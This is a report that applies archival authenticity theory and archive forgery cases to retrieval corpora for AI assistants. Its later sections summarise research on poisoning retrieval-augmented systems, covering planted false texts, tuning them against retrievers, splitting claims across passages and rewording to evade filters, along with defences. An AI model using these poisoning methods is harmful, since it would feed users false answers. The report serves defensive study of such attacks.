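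**Controlled writing** is most at risk where the ingestion software connects to the source. If the software reads a whole shared drive through a single service account, the index's log records that account instead of the person who wrote the file. The index also needs its own protection, because anyone who can write to it directly can insert a passage that has no source document. Two checks would expose these gaps. A tester can use an ordinary employee's account to save a harmless document containing an unusual phrase, then ask the assistant about the phrase and see whether the log records that account. The operator can also match every passage in the index to a source document and investigate those without one.

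Requirement A.3 helps an operator recover from an attack. InterPARES requires organisations to be able to restore any back-up copy and then replay later changes from the audit trail, and it explicitly includes the indexes needed to reach the records. An operator with this ability could restore a poisoned index to its state before the planted document arrived, then reapply only the legitimate changes. Without it, the operator may have to either trust a damaged index or rebuild it from sources that contain the same forgery.

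Logs are weaker protection against insiders who can rewrite them. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) describes one response, the British project ARCHANGEL, which ran from 2017 to 2019 with the UK National Archives among its partners. The project stored digital signatures of archived content on a blockchain, a ledger that several institutions hold jointly, and linked each change to all the earlier versions, so no single archive could alter its records unnoticed. The method worked, but it needed staff and equipment at every partner, and the size of the ledger's blocks limited one trial collection of video to 256 minutes. For the travel policy, such a ledger could prove that nobody had altered version 3 or version 4, but somebody would still have to record which of them applies.

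The **authoritative version** resolves the conflict between 150 and 120 euros. The signed policy governs, and the wiki page is only a note about an earlier edition, regardless of when it was last edited. InterPARES ties this status to an office with primary responsibility for each class of record, partly to reduce duplication, and expects the official copy to be under controls that other copies lack. It also allows several authoritative copies for different purposes, so payroll and the travel desk might each keep one.

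A crawler that collects everything it can reach will lose this distinction, and duplicates make the loss worse. If five teams have pasted the old limit into their own pages, the outdated figure can take five places in a top-k result while the policy gets one. To check, the operator can choose a subject, collect every passage that gives a value for it, and count the conflicts in which no metadata marks the governing document. The condition is graded because mail and chat rarely have official versions, but an operator could reasonably make it mandatory for drug doses or legal deadlines.

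### What copying loses

Whether a corpus meets the condition of **documented copying** depends on how formatted pages are converted to plain passages. According to Ohio State University Libraries' guidance, a record may lose reliability and authenticity if the relationships between its data elements are not preserved. Suppose the travel policy sets out its limits in a table, with cities in rows and staff grades in columns. Extraction may turn the table into a string of city names and figures that keeps every number but no longer shows which employee gets which amount. Losing strikethrough is just as misleading, because a draft in which someone crossed out 150 and wrote 180 may yield both numbers as ordinary text.

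The flattened table is not a faithful copy by InterPARES's standard, because the table's layout carried part of its meaning. Losing a company logo would not matter. The operator can find out what was lost by comparing a few documents in each file format with their stored text and noting what is missing. It should also record the date and software version of each conversion, so that if one version of a PDF reader turns out to have dropped footnotes, the operator can find the passages that version produced.

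Some systems index model-written summaries alongside passages from the original. Because the model composed new sentences, such a summary is, in archival terms, a new document by a different writer rather than a copy, and it should be labeled that way.

### Withdrawals that reach every copy

According to InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria*, authenticity is most at risk when records move between people, systems or applications, because a system's controls are effective only inside that system. A retrieval pipeline moves each document several times, typically from a file store to an extraction service, then to an index and then to a cache of recent results. Archivists protect against this risk by registering each transfer, confirming that whoever ordered it had the authority to do so, and checking that what arrived matches what was supposed to arrive. Comparing the index with the current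 source files every night would give a corpus much the same protection.

**Unbroken custody** in archival theory protects records from alteration and loss. An assistant also needs it to remove deleted content. If the company deletes the wiki page, the 120-euro passage must be removed from the index, the cache and any summary based on it. Requirement A.8 covers only the documentation that must accompany records when they leave a live system, so the duty to find and remove copies extends that requirement.

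In *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination"), a post in a blog series on AI security, Eric (2026) showed what happens when a document is revoked at the source but the retrieval corpus isn't rebuilt. The test corpus held one refund policy. Its approved version allowed 30 days, and an unreviewed version from an outside editor allowed 180. Eric let the second version into the corpus, revoked it at the source, and later rebuilt the corpus, running five queries at the start and five after each step. After the revocation, the source register correctly listed the 30-day policy as in force, but all five queries still retrieved the 180-day text and sent it to the model. After the rebuild, none of the five queries retrieved that text.

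The experiment used a simple word-matching search over a single document, so repeating it five times was bound to give the same result. It demonstrates how the fault can occur, but not how often it does in practice. However, Eric lists ordinary causes that don't require an attacker, such as a failed rebuild, a blocked queue, a cache that keeps results too long or an incomplete deletion.

To check that deletion works, the operator should withdraw a test document, repeat a fixed question until the old text stops coming back, note how long that took, and then look for the text in caches, replicas and back-ups. An administrator's screen that shows the document as deleted proves little, because it displays the state of the source. The test will still miss some copies. If an employee asked the assistant about hotels in August, pasted its answer into a planning document and saved that to the shared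 drive, the old hotel limit is back in the corpus under a new file name. Finding it would require a recorded link between the answer and its source.

Another approach is to make fewer copies. Murray and Sternfeld point to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI application query an outside system when a user asks a question. When a museum corrects a painting's ownership history, the correction is available at once, with no index to rebuild. They see MCP as a way for institutions to keep control of access to their content and so preserve its integrity. Their own examples, servers for the Rijksmuseum and the Smithsonian, call for some caution because individual developers built them from open data and, as far as Murray and Sternfeld could tell, neither museum had formally endorsed them. The chain of custody therefore has to include the third-party code that connects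 the museum to the reader.

### Context that reaches the model and the reader

A system can satisfy the other six conditions and still fail the last one, **context at use**. The index may hold the date, author and version of every passage, while the software that assembles the prompt includes only the text. To check for this, the operator can save a sample of complete prompts and see whether each passage includes its origin. The citations shown to readers need a similar check. A link labelled "Source 2" helps an employee less than one labelled "Travel policy, version 4, finance department, in force since March 2026".

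Archives do this work through archival description, an account of a whole body of records that readers consult before they open a box. InterPARES calls it a collective attestation because it attests to the relationships between records as well as to the records themselves. Retrieval cuts across those relationships by design, placing a passage from the finance department beside one from the sales team and another from a wiki as if they belonged together.

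Whether the 200-euro limit is valid depends on how the documents are related. Suppose the finance director had replied to the sales manager's e-mail, "Agreed, for Lisbon only." The higher limit would then apply only to three people on one trip. Ranking documents by authority would miss this exception, because it would put the policy above the e-mail. The assistant needs the reply, which is connected to the e-mail only by their shared thread, an everyday example of an archival bond. With that link, the assistant could answer that the limit is 150 euros a night, and that the finance director approved 200 for the three colleagues at the Lisbon fair in May.

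The condition is mandatory insofar as it requires labels to be delivered to the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether models take account of them. Some context is also never written down, so no metadata scheme can deliver it. In *Trusted Data Forever*, Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues (2022) describe a plan to preserve data from emergency call centres for research. The data typically list each call with its category and response time, but not the weather or traffic that made people ring. The researchers worried that outsiders would misread the data without the staff's unwritten knowledge.

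### Content credentials for documents

A file's identity often gets lost as it circulates, and an obvious solution is to embed it in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a technology industry body, publishes a specification for doing this. Its Content Credentials are cryptographically signed data about where a digital item came from and how people or software have edited it. Archives are interested, Murray and Sternfeld explain, because by the 2010s institutions kept careful provenance inside their own repositories, but platforms often stripped the metadata once content circulated, where readers most needed it. A repository could use a credential to declare that a file is a copy for public access, that AI software processed it under a documented policy, or that staff had checked its integrity.

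The early adopters Murray and Sternfeld list are mostly phone and camera makers, along with Adobe's software. In a retrieval corpus, the signature on a text document does not cover the passages that the ingestion software cuts from it, a problem that mostly doesn't arise for photographs on a news site. A credential on the travel policy would let the software confirm that the file came from the holder of the finance department's key and that nobody had altered it since it was signed. The operator can record the result of that check in each passage's metadata, but a reader is then trusting the operator's index rather than the finance department's signature.

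*For AI Systems, Provenance Is Fundamental to Building Knowledge, Trust, and Assessment* (2026), from NISO, the American standards body for libraries and publishers, describes C2PA as a chain-of-custody approach that follows content from creator to consumer. It argues that generative AI breaks this chain, but considers RAG more promising than a model's training data because a retrieval system can keep its sources. NISO planned to test ways of signalling provenance in quick pilots before writing any formal recommendation.

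Even a credential that survived every step would leave parts of the hotel question open, because version 3 of the policy and the sales manager's e-mail could both carry valid ones. Credentials can also compromise privacy. The Starling Lab, a partnership of Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, uses C2PA to attach the time, the location and the camera's signature to testimony when it is recorded. Those details help prove that a recording is genuine, but Murray and Sternfeld caution that the same kind of data can endanger people once it leaves the institution that collected it.

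### How archivists have approached AI

Machine-learning researchers have looked to archives for guidance since at least 2020, mainly on how to collect training data responsibly. Archivists have mostly asked what AI can do for archives. *Tracing the Past, Predicting the Future*, a 2025 review of AI in archival science, analyses 45 papers from 2011 to 2023 and discusses how AI can help retain, appraise and organise records.

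InterPARES Trust AI, the latest stage of the research programme behind the authenticity requirements, set out both to apply AI to records and to bring archival concepts to AI. It runs from 2021 to 2026, with Duranti as principal investigator. Frontoni and colleagues list four aims, one of which is to make sure that archival concepts inform the development of responsible AI, and they ask what the resulting AI would look like. The early studies mostly apply AI to records. One trains neural networks to tell the front of a parchment from the back, find the text and recognise a notary's sign. The call-centre study is more relevant to a retrieval corpus, since it covers what must accompany a record for it to be intelligible elsewhere.

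*Artificial intelligence at the service of digital archives* (Allegrezza, 2025) reports on another study from the project, about using AI to identify or reconstitute groups of related records and enrich their metadata. This could help with context at use, because many organisations hold years of files with no recorded links between them. But a link inferred by a model is weaker evidence than one a clerk recorded when the file was opened. If the model wrongly linked the finance director's "Agreed" to the Lisbon e-mail, the assistant would report an exception that nobody had approved. Inferred links should at least be labelled as inferred.

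Some of the practical advice is similar to the seven conditions but doesn't use them. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Preparedness Guidelines for Archivists* (2026) introduces guidelines which hold that AI can support archival work only if people first make collections "AI-ready" through preparation, documentation and governance.

The two fields also use the same words for different things. Carrasco, Engvall and Dobslaw's *A Conceptual Crosswalk Between Trustworthy Records and Trustworthy AI* compares the four characteristics in ISO 15489 with the vocabulary for trustworthy AI published by NIST, the US standards institute. The definitions of authenticity are nearly the same, since both require a thing to be what it is claimed to be, though archivists look for proof in institutional procedures and NIST's terms tend to emphasise technical validation. The definitions of reliability differ more.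 For an archivist, reliability concerns the facts in a record, but in NIST's vocabulary a reliable system is one that performs as required without failure. An assistant that answers "120 euros" every time it is asked the hotel question is consistent even if the figure is wrong, and a buyer who reads "reliable" in a supplier's brochure could mistake it for a promise about the documents.

Carrasco and colleagues also reviewed 151 papers on trustworthy AI and found that only about 30% explicitly defined trustworthiness. NIST's framework, in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists characteristics such as safety, security, transparency and fairness, but has no separate heading for authenticity. NIST is revising the framework, but a company could work through the current headings without being prompted to check whether its travel policy is the signed one.

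### What was once true and what is true now

Archives preserve what people said and did, and a superseded policy is as authentic as the one that replaced it. But most people who question an assistant want to know what applies today, and none of the dates in requirement A.1 marks when a record's contents stop applying. An archive has little need for that date, because its readers study the past. In a retrieval corpus, somebody has to add it when a new version appears, usually long after whoever wrote the old one has moved on to other work.

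The two purposes also conflict over deletion. Removing the wiki page makes today's answer safer, but it may destroy the only explanation of why an employee received 120 euros a night in 2023. An alternative is to keep the page, with its end date, but exclude it from the default search. The withdrawal test still applies, except that the old text should disappear from answers about the present and remain in answers about the past.

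Another difficulty is that much of a typical corpus does not consist of records. InterPARES reserves the word for documents with a fixed form, stable content and links to an identifiable activity. A wiki page that changes every week has none of these reliably, and a chat thread may have only the link to an activity. If the operator saves a dated snapshot whenever it indexes such a page, each passage will at least refer to a fixed text, though the snapshot cannot supply authority that the page lacked.

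Duranti's worry about offices that keep their own records applies even more to a company that runs an assistant over its own complaint files or safety reports, because the company controls the index, the logs and the prompts as well as the documents.

Readers of archives also do more of the checking themselves. Murray and Sternfeld leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source is true. A historian expects to compare documents and doubt them, but an employee booking a hotel does not, so someone at the company has to compare the documents in advance. The signed policy may be authentic, current and properly labelled even though the finance department has quietly been paying 160 euros since the summer.

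## Forged and altered records found in archives

The seven conditions draw on a theory that predicts little forgery among records in responsible custody. Three cases from large public institutions test that prediction. Someone changed one digit in a genuine presidential pardon at the US National Archives. People planted whole forged documents at the UK National Archives and in several London art archives, and a historian and many art dealers then relied on them.

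### One digit in a Lincoln pardon

On 14 April 1864 Abraham Lincoln pardoned Patrick Murphy, a Union soldier court-martialed for desertion. By 1998 someone had changed the year on Lincoln's handwritten pardon to 1865, so that it bore the date on which John Wilkes Booth shot him. The change made a routine pardon look as if it might have been Lincoln's last official act.

Thomas Lowry, a retired doctor who researched Lincoln, won national press coverage in 1998 for discovering the pardon. The archives displayed it in the Rotunda, the hall that houses the Declaration of Independence, and Lowry cited it in a book the next year. Civil War magazines repeated the story. The archives' staff relied on the pardon too. The archivist Trevor Plante used it on tours, according to *The logic of archival authenticity*, a study of forgeries in archives (Kastenhofer, 2015).

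Plante noticed that the 5 was darker than the rest of the date and seemed to cover another digit. Investigators asked Lowry, a recognised expert, for help, but he broke off contact once he learned why. The US National Archives announced in *National Archives Discovers Date Change on Lincoln Record* (2011) that he had confessed on 12 January 2011 to taking a fountain pen into a research room and changing the year in fadeproof ink. Barakat reported in *Virginia Historian Thomas P. Lowry Denies Tampering with Abraham Lincoln Pardon* that Lowry has also denied doing so. The false date had stood for at least 12 years, and the five-year limit for prosecution had passed.

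The archives banned Lowry for life and withdrew the pardon from public use, fearing that its new fame would lead to more mishandling. Nobody could restore the original date, because whoever changed it had partly erased the 4. The announcement described no new rules for research rooms. The rules already prohibited the pen, so if the confession was true, the archives had failed to enforce them.

### Planted papers at the UK National Archives

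Martin Allen wrote three books about Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany, published in 2000, 2003 and 2005. He claimed, among other things, that the Duke of Windsor had passed secrets to Hitler and that British agents had murdered Heinrich Himmler on Churchill's orders. He cited letters and telegrams in files at the National Archives in Kew, London, as evidence. The National Archives puts the number of forgeries at 29 in its catalogue entry for the papers, *Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records*.

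Sources differ on the number of files. History News Network's *Martin Allen*, an extract from an article by the journalist Ben Fenton, gives 12, but the catalogue lists 14. The difference may be because two of the 14 files held six suspect papers that the archives judged by formatting, dating and style, without laboratory tests.

Nobody has established who planted the papers. Lewis, in *Writer based books on forged national archive files*, reports that they were planted between 2000 and 2005, and that Allen is believed to be the only reader who had checked out all the affected files. Allen told police he was innocent and said he had naturally come across the papers because he was a thorough researcher. He later suggested that somebody had replaced genuine documents with clumsy copies to discredit him. Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to bring a case, partly because of his poor health. Kastenhofer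 states as fact that Allen inserted the papers, which the evidence does not prove.

In October 2004 a historian of the Second World War wrote to the archives to question some of the documents, but staff made only a limited examination and reached no firm conclusion. Allen's third book came out the following May. In June 2005 Fenton, then at the *Daily Telegraph*, raised the same doubts, and his newspaper paid for a forensic examination of five documents under the archives' supervision, which found that all five were forgeries. The archives then investigated other documents that Allen had cited.

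The forgeries were poorly made. The forger had typed all 29 documents on four typewriters, added letterheads with a laser printer and left pencil marks under the inked signatures. In a letter dated October 1943, the British envoy to Sweden appeared to call himself an ambassador, a rank he did not hold at the time.

In 2007 archive staff moved the forgeries into a separate series, arranged by the file in which each was found. Readers can still consult them, but the catalogue gives their legal status as "Non record material". By 2008 the archives had installed cameras and staff were regularly patrolling the reading rooms. Readers now also have to show identification and proof of address, according to Kastenhofer.

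### False histories for forged paintings

John Drewe used archives to give forged paintings a false provenance, the history of owners, sales and exhibitions by which dealers partly judge a picture. From 1986 he commissioned works in the style of Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and other modern artists from John Myatt, an art teacher. Drewe put his effort into the documents, while Myatt admitted taking no trouble over technique and used emulsion paints that did not exist when the pictures were supposedly made.

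Carter (2007), in *Tainted Archives*, describes how Drewe gained access to archives. In 1989 Drewe applied for a reader's ticket at the National Art Library, part of London's Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A), and named as his referee a "Dr. John Cockett", his own original name. The same year he gave two forged works to a fund-raising auction at the Institute of Contemporary Arts, which then let him use its archives unsupervised. He also gave the Tate Gallery £20,000 towards cataloguing its archive, which he visited regularly in the summer of 1991. Houghton (2003), in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance*, suspects that the gift was meant both to give him special standing and to speed up the cataloguing of papers he wanted to use.

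Houghton, who was head of the Tate's library and archive, lists what staff knew John Drewe had planted there. Drewe had added a photograph of a forged Giacometti to an album of works handled by a London gallery in the 1950s, and had replaced at least two original exhibition catalogues with forgeries. At least one more forged catalogue stood in the National Art Library. The V&A's *Forged exhibition catalogue produced by John Drewe to authenticate forged works* dates it to about 1993 and says its title differed only slightly from the original's. The original exhibition was "by members of the entertainment world", and the forged one was "with contributions from" them. Drewe had also rusted the staples and stained the pages.

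Carter writes of thousands of false records spread through the archives, far more than Houghton lists. Drewe could also forge paperwork without placing it in an archive. He could photocopy a dealer's genuine letterhead, type a false bill of sale beneath it, add an image of the archive's stamp and photocopy the result. A buyer who accepted the copy would believe the original was in a national collection. When dealers asked the Tate to confirm some of these copies, its archivist, Jennifer Booth, could not find the originals. She first suspected misfiling or theft, and only later that the originals had never existed.

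Christie's, Sotheby's and Phillips all accepted the paintings. Houghton recalls a Nicholson expert who doubted one picture but said he must be mistaken when shown the paperwork. Bailey (1998) reported in *Exploitation of the Tate Archives* that one forged Nicholson sold for $175,000 in the United States.

Suspicions about Drewe had no effect for years. The Giacometti Foundation and several dealers approached the Tate's archive in 1993. Booth suspected Drewe, but her supervisor told her not to act without hard evidence. In her account, *Dr Drewe* (2003), she recalls that her boss called her paranoid. The breakthrough came after Drewe's partner separated from him in 1995 and took what he had left in their house to the Tate and the police.

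The National Art Library also owned a second, genuine copy of a catalogue that Drewe had replaced. The genuine copy listed one Giacometti and the forgery listed three. In *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016), the V&A considers this one of the discoveries instrumental in his downfall. Police arrested Drewe in April 1996, up to seven years after he had first gained access to the archives, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison in February 1999. By then, investigators had traced only 60 of about 200 forged pictures, according to Bailey's *The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century* (1999). Later counts of the traced pictures range from about 70 to 80.

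Buncombe (1999) reports in *Art fraud of the century fooled Tate* that both the Tate and the V&A tightened their procedures. Houghton also concluded that donors must get no special access, though she admitted that this could be diplomatically difficult.

### How forgeries borrow credibility

Kastenhofer argues that a forgery in an archive gains credibility in two ways. Archivists keep one creator's records together and presume that the whole group is authentic, so the genuine records make the forged one more believable. Readers also trust the institution, and therefore everything it holds. Cataloguing doesn't prevent either effect, because archivists describe records without testing their authenticity.

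Drewe exploited both sources by placing his photographs and catalogues where a researcher would expect them. The papers at Kew depended mostly on the institution. One of the archives' experts told police that the papers were in files with little or no connection to their contents, so the surrounding records should have made a careful reader suspicious. But readers of Allen's books saw only references to the files, much as the user of an AI assistant may see only a link.

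Discovering forged records also casts doubt on genuine ones. Carter notes that everything Drewe or his helpers might have handled is now suspect. Fenton described his concern about the National Archives as "the poisoning of the well" (Lincoln Daily News, 2008).

Kastenhofer concludes that archives cannot verify authenticity and should label each record with how strongly they presume it to be authentic. Such labels would be more honest than one presumption for millions of papers. But she is too pessimistic about verification. Forensic tests settled the status of the first five papers from Kew, and comparison with a duplicate exposed Drewe's catalogue. An archive can't examine every document this way, but it can examine one when someone raises a specific doubt. Both British institutions were slow to do so.

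### Whether custody failed

These cases challenge Jenkinson's argument for custody, but he knew about the risk of forgery. Carter cites his observation that forgers of all periods had tried to plant documents in public archives because nobody would question them there. Jenkinson still trusted unbroken custody to keep forgeries out, except in rare cases when someone had violated it without the archive knowing.

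On that reading, the cases don't refute him, because the institutions lost control of their records for the few minutes in which somebody altered a date or slipped a photograph into an album. But this defence makes his claim much less useful, because the institutions thought their custody was intact and learned otherwise only through the forgeries. Custody is good evidence against forgery only if an archive can independently confirm that it was unbroken.

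Unbroken custody, if it means only that every holder is known, does not guarantee that a record is unaltered. Someone altered the Lincoln pardon while the US National Archives held it.

The planted papers also show that a record of a file's custody doesn't necessarily cover each sheet in it. Archives rarely have the staff to list their holdings item by item, so an archivist may know where a wartime file has been since its transfer but not how many letters it should contain. A sheet that somebody added in 2003 then appears to have the same history as the rest of the file.

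Sometimes a record's own creator falsifies it, and custody then only preserves the falsehood. Kastenhofer describes medieval clerics who wrote and backdated charters for property that their churches had been granted by word of mouth. The grants were often real, even though the charters were forged. She also saw professors at the University of Vienna backdate oral examinations because the computer system accepted only dates within the semester.

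### Why these cases give no rate

These cases can't be used to calculate how common forgery is, because they include only detected forgeries. The catalogue at Kew covers more than 27 million records, but dividing the 29 forgeries found there by that number would not give a meaningful rate, since investigators looked mainly at documents cited by one author. Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005) reports that officials called this the first reported case of suspected fakes in the national repository, but the lack of earlier reports is as much evidence that people rarely checked for forgeries as that forgeries were rare.

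The known cases are probably unrepresentative. Investigators could draw on a dark numeral, laser-printed letterheads, a duplicate catalogue and a former partner willing to talk. A forger who used the right materials, made modest claims and worked alone might never attract attention. Archives also have a reason not to search thoroughly for forgeries. As Kastenhofer points out, even admitting that a collection may contain an unknown number of them can hurt an archive's credibility and budget.

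### Guarding against insertion as well as theft

David Thomas, a senior archivist at the UK National Archives, gave a talk on forgery that the archives published in August 2009. Kastenhofer quotes him as saying that he had spent about a decade trying to stop people from stealing records, while the introduction of false ones was "something that until quite recently we haven't defended ourselves against". The danger was already known, since Drewe had gone to prison ten years earlier and Houghton had made the same point about librarians and archivists in general in 2003. The planting at Kew took place at about the time these warnings became public.

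Inserted documents may be neglected partly because they are harder to notice than theft, which the next reader to request the missing item will discover. A reader who comes across an inserted document may be pleased to have found it.

The presumption of authenticity makes inserting false papers more rewarding, because a forgery gains the most credibility in the collection that readers question least. An archive that relies on this presumption therefore has to control what people add or alter as strictly as what they remove. Supervision alone may not be enough. Houghton remained baffled that someone had put a photograph into a bound album while a staff member sat a few feet from at most five readers. A list of the album's contents made before Drewe arrived would have shown that the photograph did not belong there.

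Such lists take a lot of work to make for paper records but little for a retrieval corpus, because software can register every document and record its digest at ingestion. Controlling additions is harder. Readers in an archive never need to write in the files, but employees add to a shared drive every day, so an operator cannot simply ban additions, and the register will include any forgery added through an authorised account. For documents that set rules or state doses, the operator can wait to presume a new version genuine until someone with the authority to issue it has confirmed it.

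## Experiments with planted false documents

A document planted in a retrieval corpus can mislead an AI system only if the retriever fetches it and the model bases its answer on it. The forged papers at Kew similarly had to be found and believed, but a reader had to order the right file, whereas a retriever fetches the planted document every time somebody asks the right question. Researchers have measured how often planted documents succeed, usually by adding false texts to a public test collection and asking questions whose answers they already know.

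### Two conditions for a planted text

Many of these experiments build on the design that Zou, Geng and colleagues set out in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker chooses a question Q and a false answer R. For example, Q might be "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and R might be "Tim Cook". The corpus D is a set of texts, to which the attacker adds a planted set Γ. If S(Q, T) is the similarity between the question and a text T, the retriever returns:

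E(Q) = the k texts in D ∪ Γ with the highest S(Q, T)

The model answers from those k texts. Over M target questions, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share for which the model gives the attacker's answer:

ASR = (1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ)) = Rᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't.

A planted text must therefore score high enough to be among the k texts and also lead the model to answer R. These two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question scores very well but contains no answer, while a persuasive false article may score too low to reach the model. Zou and colleagues wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition.

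Planted texts worked best when they contained both the question and the false claim. In one question set, texts with only the question took all the places in the retrieved results but succeeded 3% of the time. Texts with only the false claim took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts with both succeeded 97% of the time.

### A few texts among millions

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own corpus. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, has 5,233,329, also from Wikipedia. MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 passages from web pages, collected through Microsoft's Bing search engine. They picked 100 questions from each set, and for each question they planted five texts and had the retriever return five passages. In the main test, the attacker could not read the corpus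 or query the retriever or the model.

The attack succeeded for 97% of the Natural Questions, 99% of the HotpotQA questions and 91% of the MS-MARCO questions when Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers. GPT-4 gave the attacker's answer at similar rates. The attack worked about as well on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages like the one Lewis and colleagues used.

Five texts among 2,681,468 are about 0.0002% of the corpus. Retrievers pick passages by similarity, however, and in this experiment planted texts took 96% of the retrieved places on average. A retriever that picked passages at random would return one of the five for roughly one question in 107,000.

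A planted text reaches the top k whenever fewer than k other texts score higher. Passages about other subjects hardly ever score higher, so adding a million of them would shrink the planted share of the corpus but leave the top five unchanged. If N planted texts outscore everything else, they fill min(N, k)/k of the retrieved places, which is 100% when N and k are both five and 10% when N is five and k is 50.

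In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested the effect of corpus size by planting one text for each of 3,452 questions in corpora of 100,000 to 21 million passages. As the planted share of the corpus fell from 3.45% to 0.016%, the share of questions for which the planted text reached the top ten fell only from 86.4% to 74.2%. The success rate fell further, from 59.8% to 41.5%, which suggests that genuine passages in a larger corpus can counteract a planted one even when the retriever returns both.

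An operator can't rule out planted texts by sampling the corpus. An auditor who read 10,000 random passages from the Natural Questions corpus would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of the five texts planted for a given question. A more efficient check would be to list the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, submit them to the retriever, and read what it returns.

### One text, or two that look harmless

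Five texts that all make the same false claim are conspicuous, so later experiments planted fewer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed only one per question. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept that limit and wrote texts that present the false answer as a recent change to established knowledge. Their attack succeeded on 86 to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74 to 80% from HotpotQA and 61 to 63% from MS-MARCO, depending on which of four small models wrote the answers.

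*PoisonedRAG* had reached success rates of 97%, 99% and 91% with five times as many planted texts, but in far larger corpora. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only the 115 to 127 genuine passages associated with their 100 questions, then added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the corpus was false. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO, where the attack did worst. In a further test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA passages, the attack's success rate varied less than that of an older one-text attack. Lu and colleagues say that their main results do not measure performance on the full collections.

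Their findings on the generation condition show that the content of a retrieved text can matter more than its rank. On Natural Questions, the *PoisonedRAG* method got a planted text ranked first for 90% of the questions and their own method did so for 47%, yet their own method succeeded about twice as often or more. An operator who inspects only the top result for each question may therefore miss the passage that changed the answer.

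Qian tried to make planted texts hard to notice by taking a genuine passage on the subject, tuning its wording against a known retriever, and having a language model add the false claim in the same style. With one planted text per question, the method succeeded on 57.5% of questions from Natural Questions, using a corpus of 361,000 passages, and 54.8% of those from MS-MARCO, using the full corpus. The success rate averaged 39% against retrievers the texts had not been tuned for.

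Ten people with experience in language research then judged 600 documents, 150 of each kind. They flagged 14.7% of Qian's planted texts as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 56.7% of texts made with the *PoisonedRAG* method. The difference between Qian's texts and genuine passages narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger study might well confirm it. Even so, reviewers who miss about 85% of the planted texts and also flag some genuine passages would provide weak protection.

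*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split the false claim between two passages. One attaches the false answer to a different subject, and the other links that subject to the one in the question. Neither passage alone gives the false answer to the question, but a model that combines them will infer it. When two of the ten retrieved passages were planted, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the attacker's answer to 83 to 90% of the questions.

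Much of that success depended on trial and error. The attacker could send the system up to 25 queries per target question and use the replies to adjust the endings added to the planted passages. Without those endings, the success rate was 40 to 66%. An outsider can do this with a public chatbot that draws on pages anyone can edit, but it would be harder with a company's internal assistant.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

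The obvious defences did little against *PoisonedRAG*. When Zou and colleagues reworded the question before retrieval, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. The researchers also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. But a language model had written the planted claims fluently, so any threshold that caught most of them also caught many genuine passages. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped more, although in one test the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

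Some filters look for signs that a document was engineered to rank highly in retrieval. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two that work at the retrieval stage. RAGPart scores a document through its parts instead of only as a whole, and RAGMask hides words to see whether a few of them account for most of the document's similarity to the query. In a test with one retriever and an attack that optimises individual words, the attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence and at most 2% of the time with either filter. But neither filter can judge whether a well-written passage is false.

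Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three checks between the retriever and the model:

- A second embedding model groups the retrieved passages, and the filter keeps the largest group.
- An overlap check removes passages whose opening words repeat the question too closely.
- A memory check has a language model answer the question without any documents, then removes passages that strongly contradict its answer.

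With five planted texts per question, 50 retrieved passages and no defence, the attack succeeded 67%, 87% and 64% of the time on the three question sets. The grouping and overlap checks together reduced these rates to 3%, 14% and 4%. The overlap check accounted for most of the reduction, which alone cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

Attackers can get past the filter by rewording their planted texts. When Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the part of each text that gets it retrieved, nearly all the texts still reached the top 50, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 3% to 32%. Adding the memory check lowered that rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. They have not yet tested an attacker who knows which second embedding model the filter uses.

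The filter also failed when the retriever returned only five passages, with attack success rates of 85 to 93%. The paper attributes this to unreliable grouping with so few passages. If all five passages are false, even a perfect filter would leave the model with none, and the system would have to decline to answer.

The memory check also relies on the model already knowing the answer, a weakness that matters more for private collections than for public ones. On ten questions about events after the model's training data ended, the check abstained every time, so it removed no genuine passages and offered no protection. A question about a company's hotel limit is of the same kind, because no model learned the answer in training.

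Users can still get wrong answers when the attack success rate is low. In the Natural Questions test with reworded texts and all three checks, 15% of the answers were the attacker's, 61% were correct, and about a quarter were neither. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) criticises evaluations that mainly count how many known attacks a defence stops. It proposes keeping four matched answers for each question to show the errors a defence introduces as well as those it prevents.

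### Methods with provable bounds

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In RobustRAG, the best known, the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and software combines the answers, so a planted passage cannot affect the answers the model gives from the others.

A simplified version with majority voting shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose the retriever returns ten passages, two of them planted. The planted passages get two votes, however persuasive they are. The right answer wins if five genuine passages give it, but loses if only one does and the rest are irrelevant. The guarantee therefore holds for any wording, but only up to a certain number of planted passages, and only if enough genuine passages agree. An attacker who knows about the vote would plant more copies rather than improve the text.

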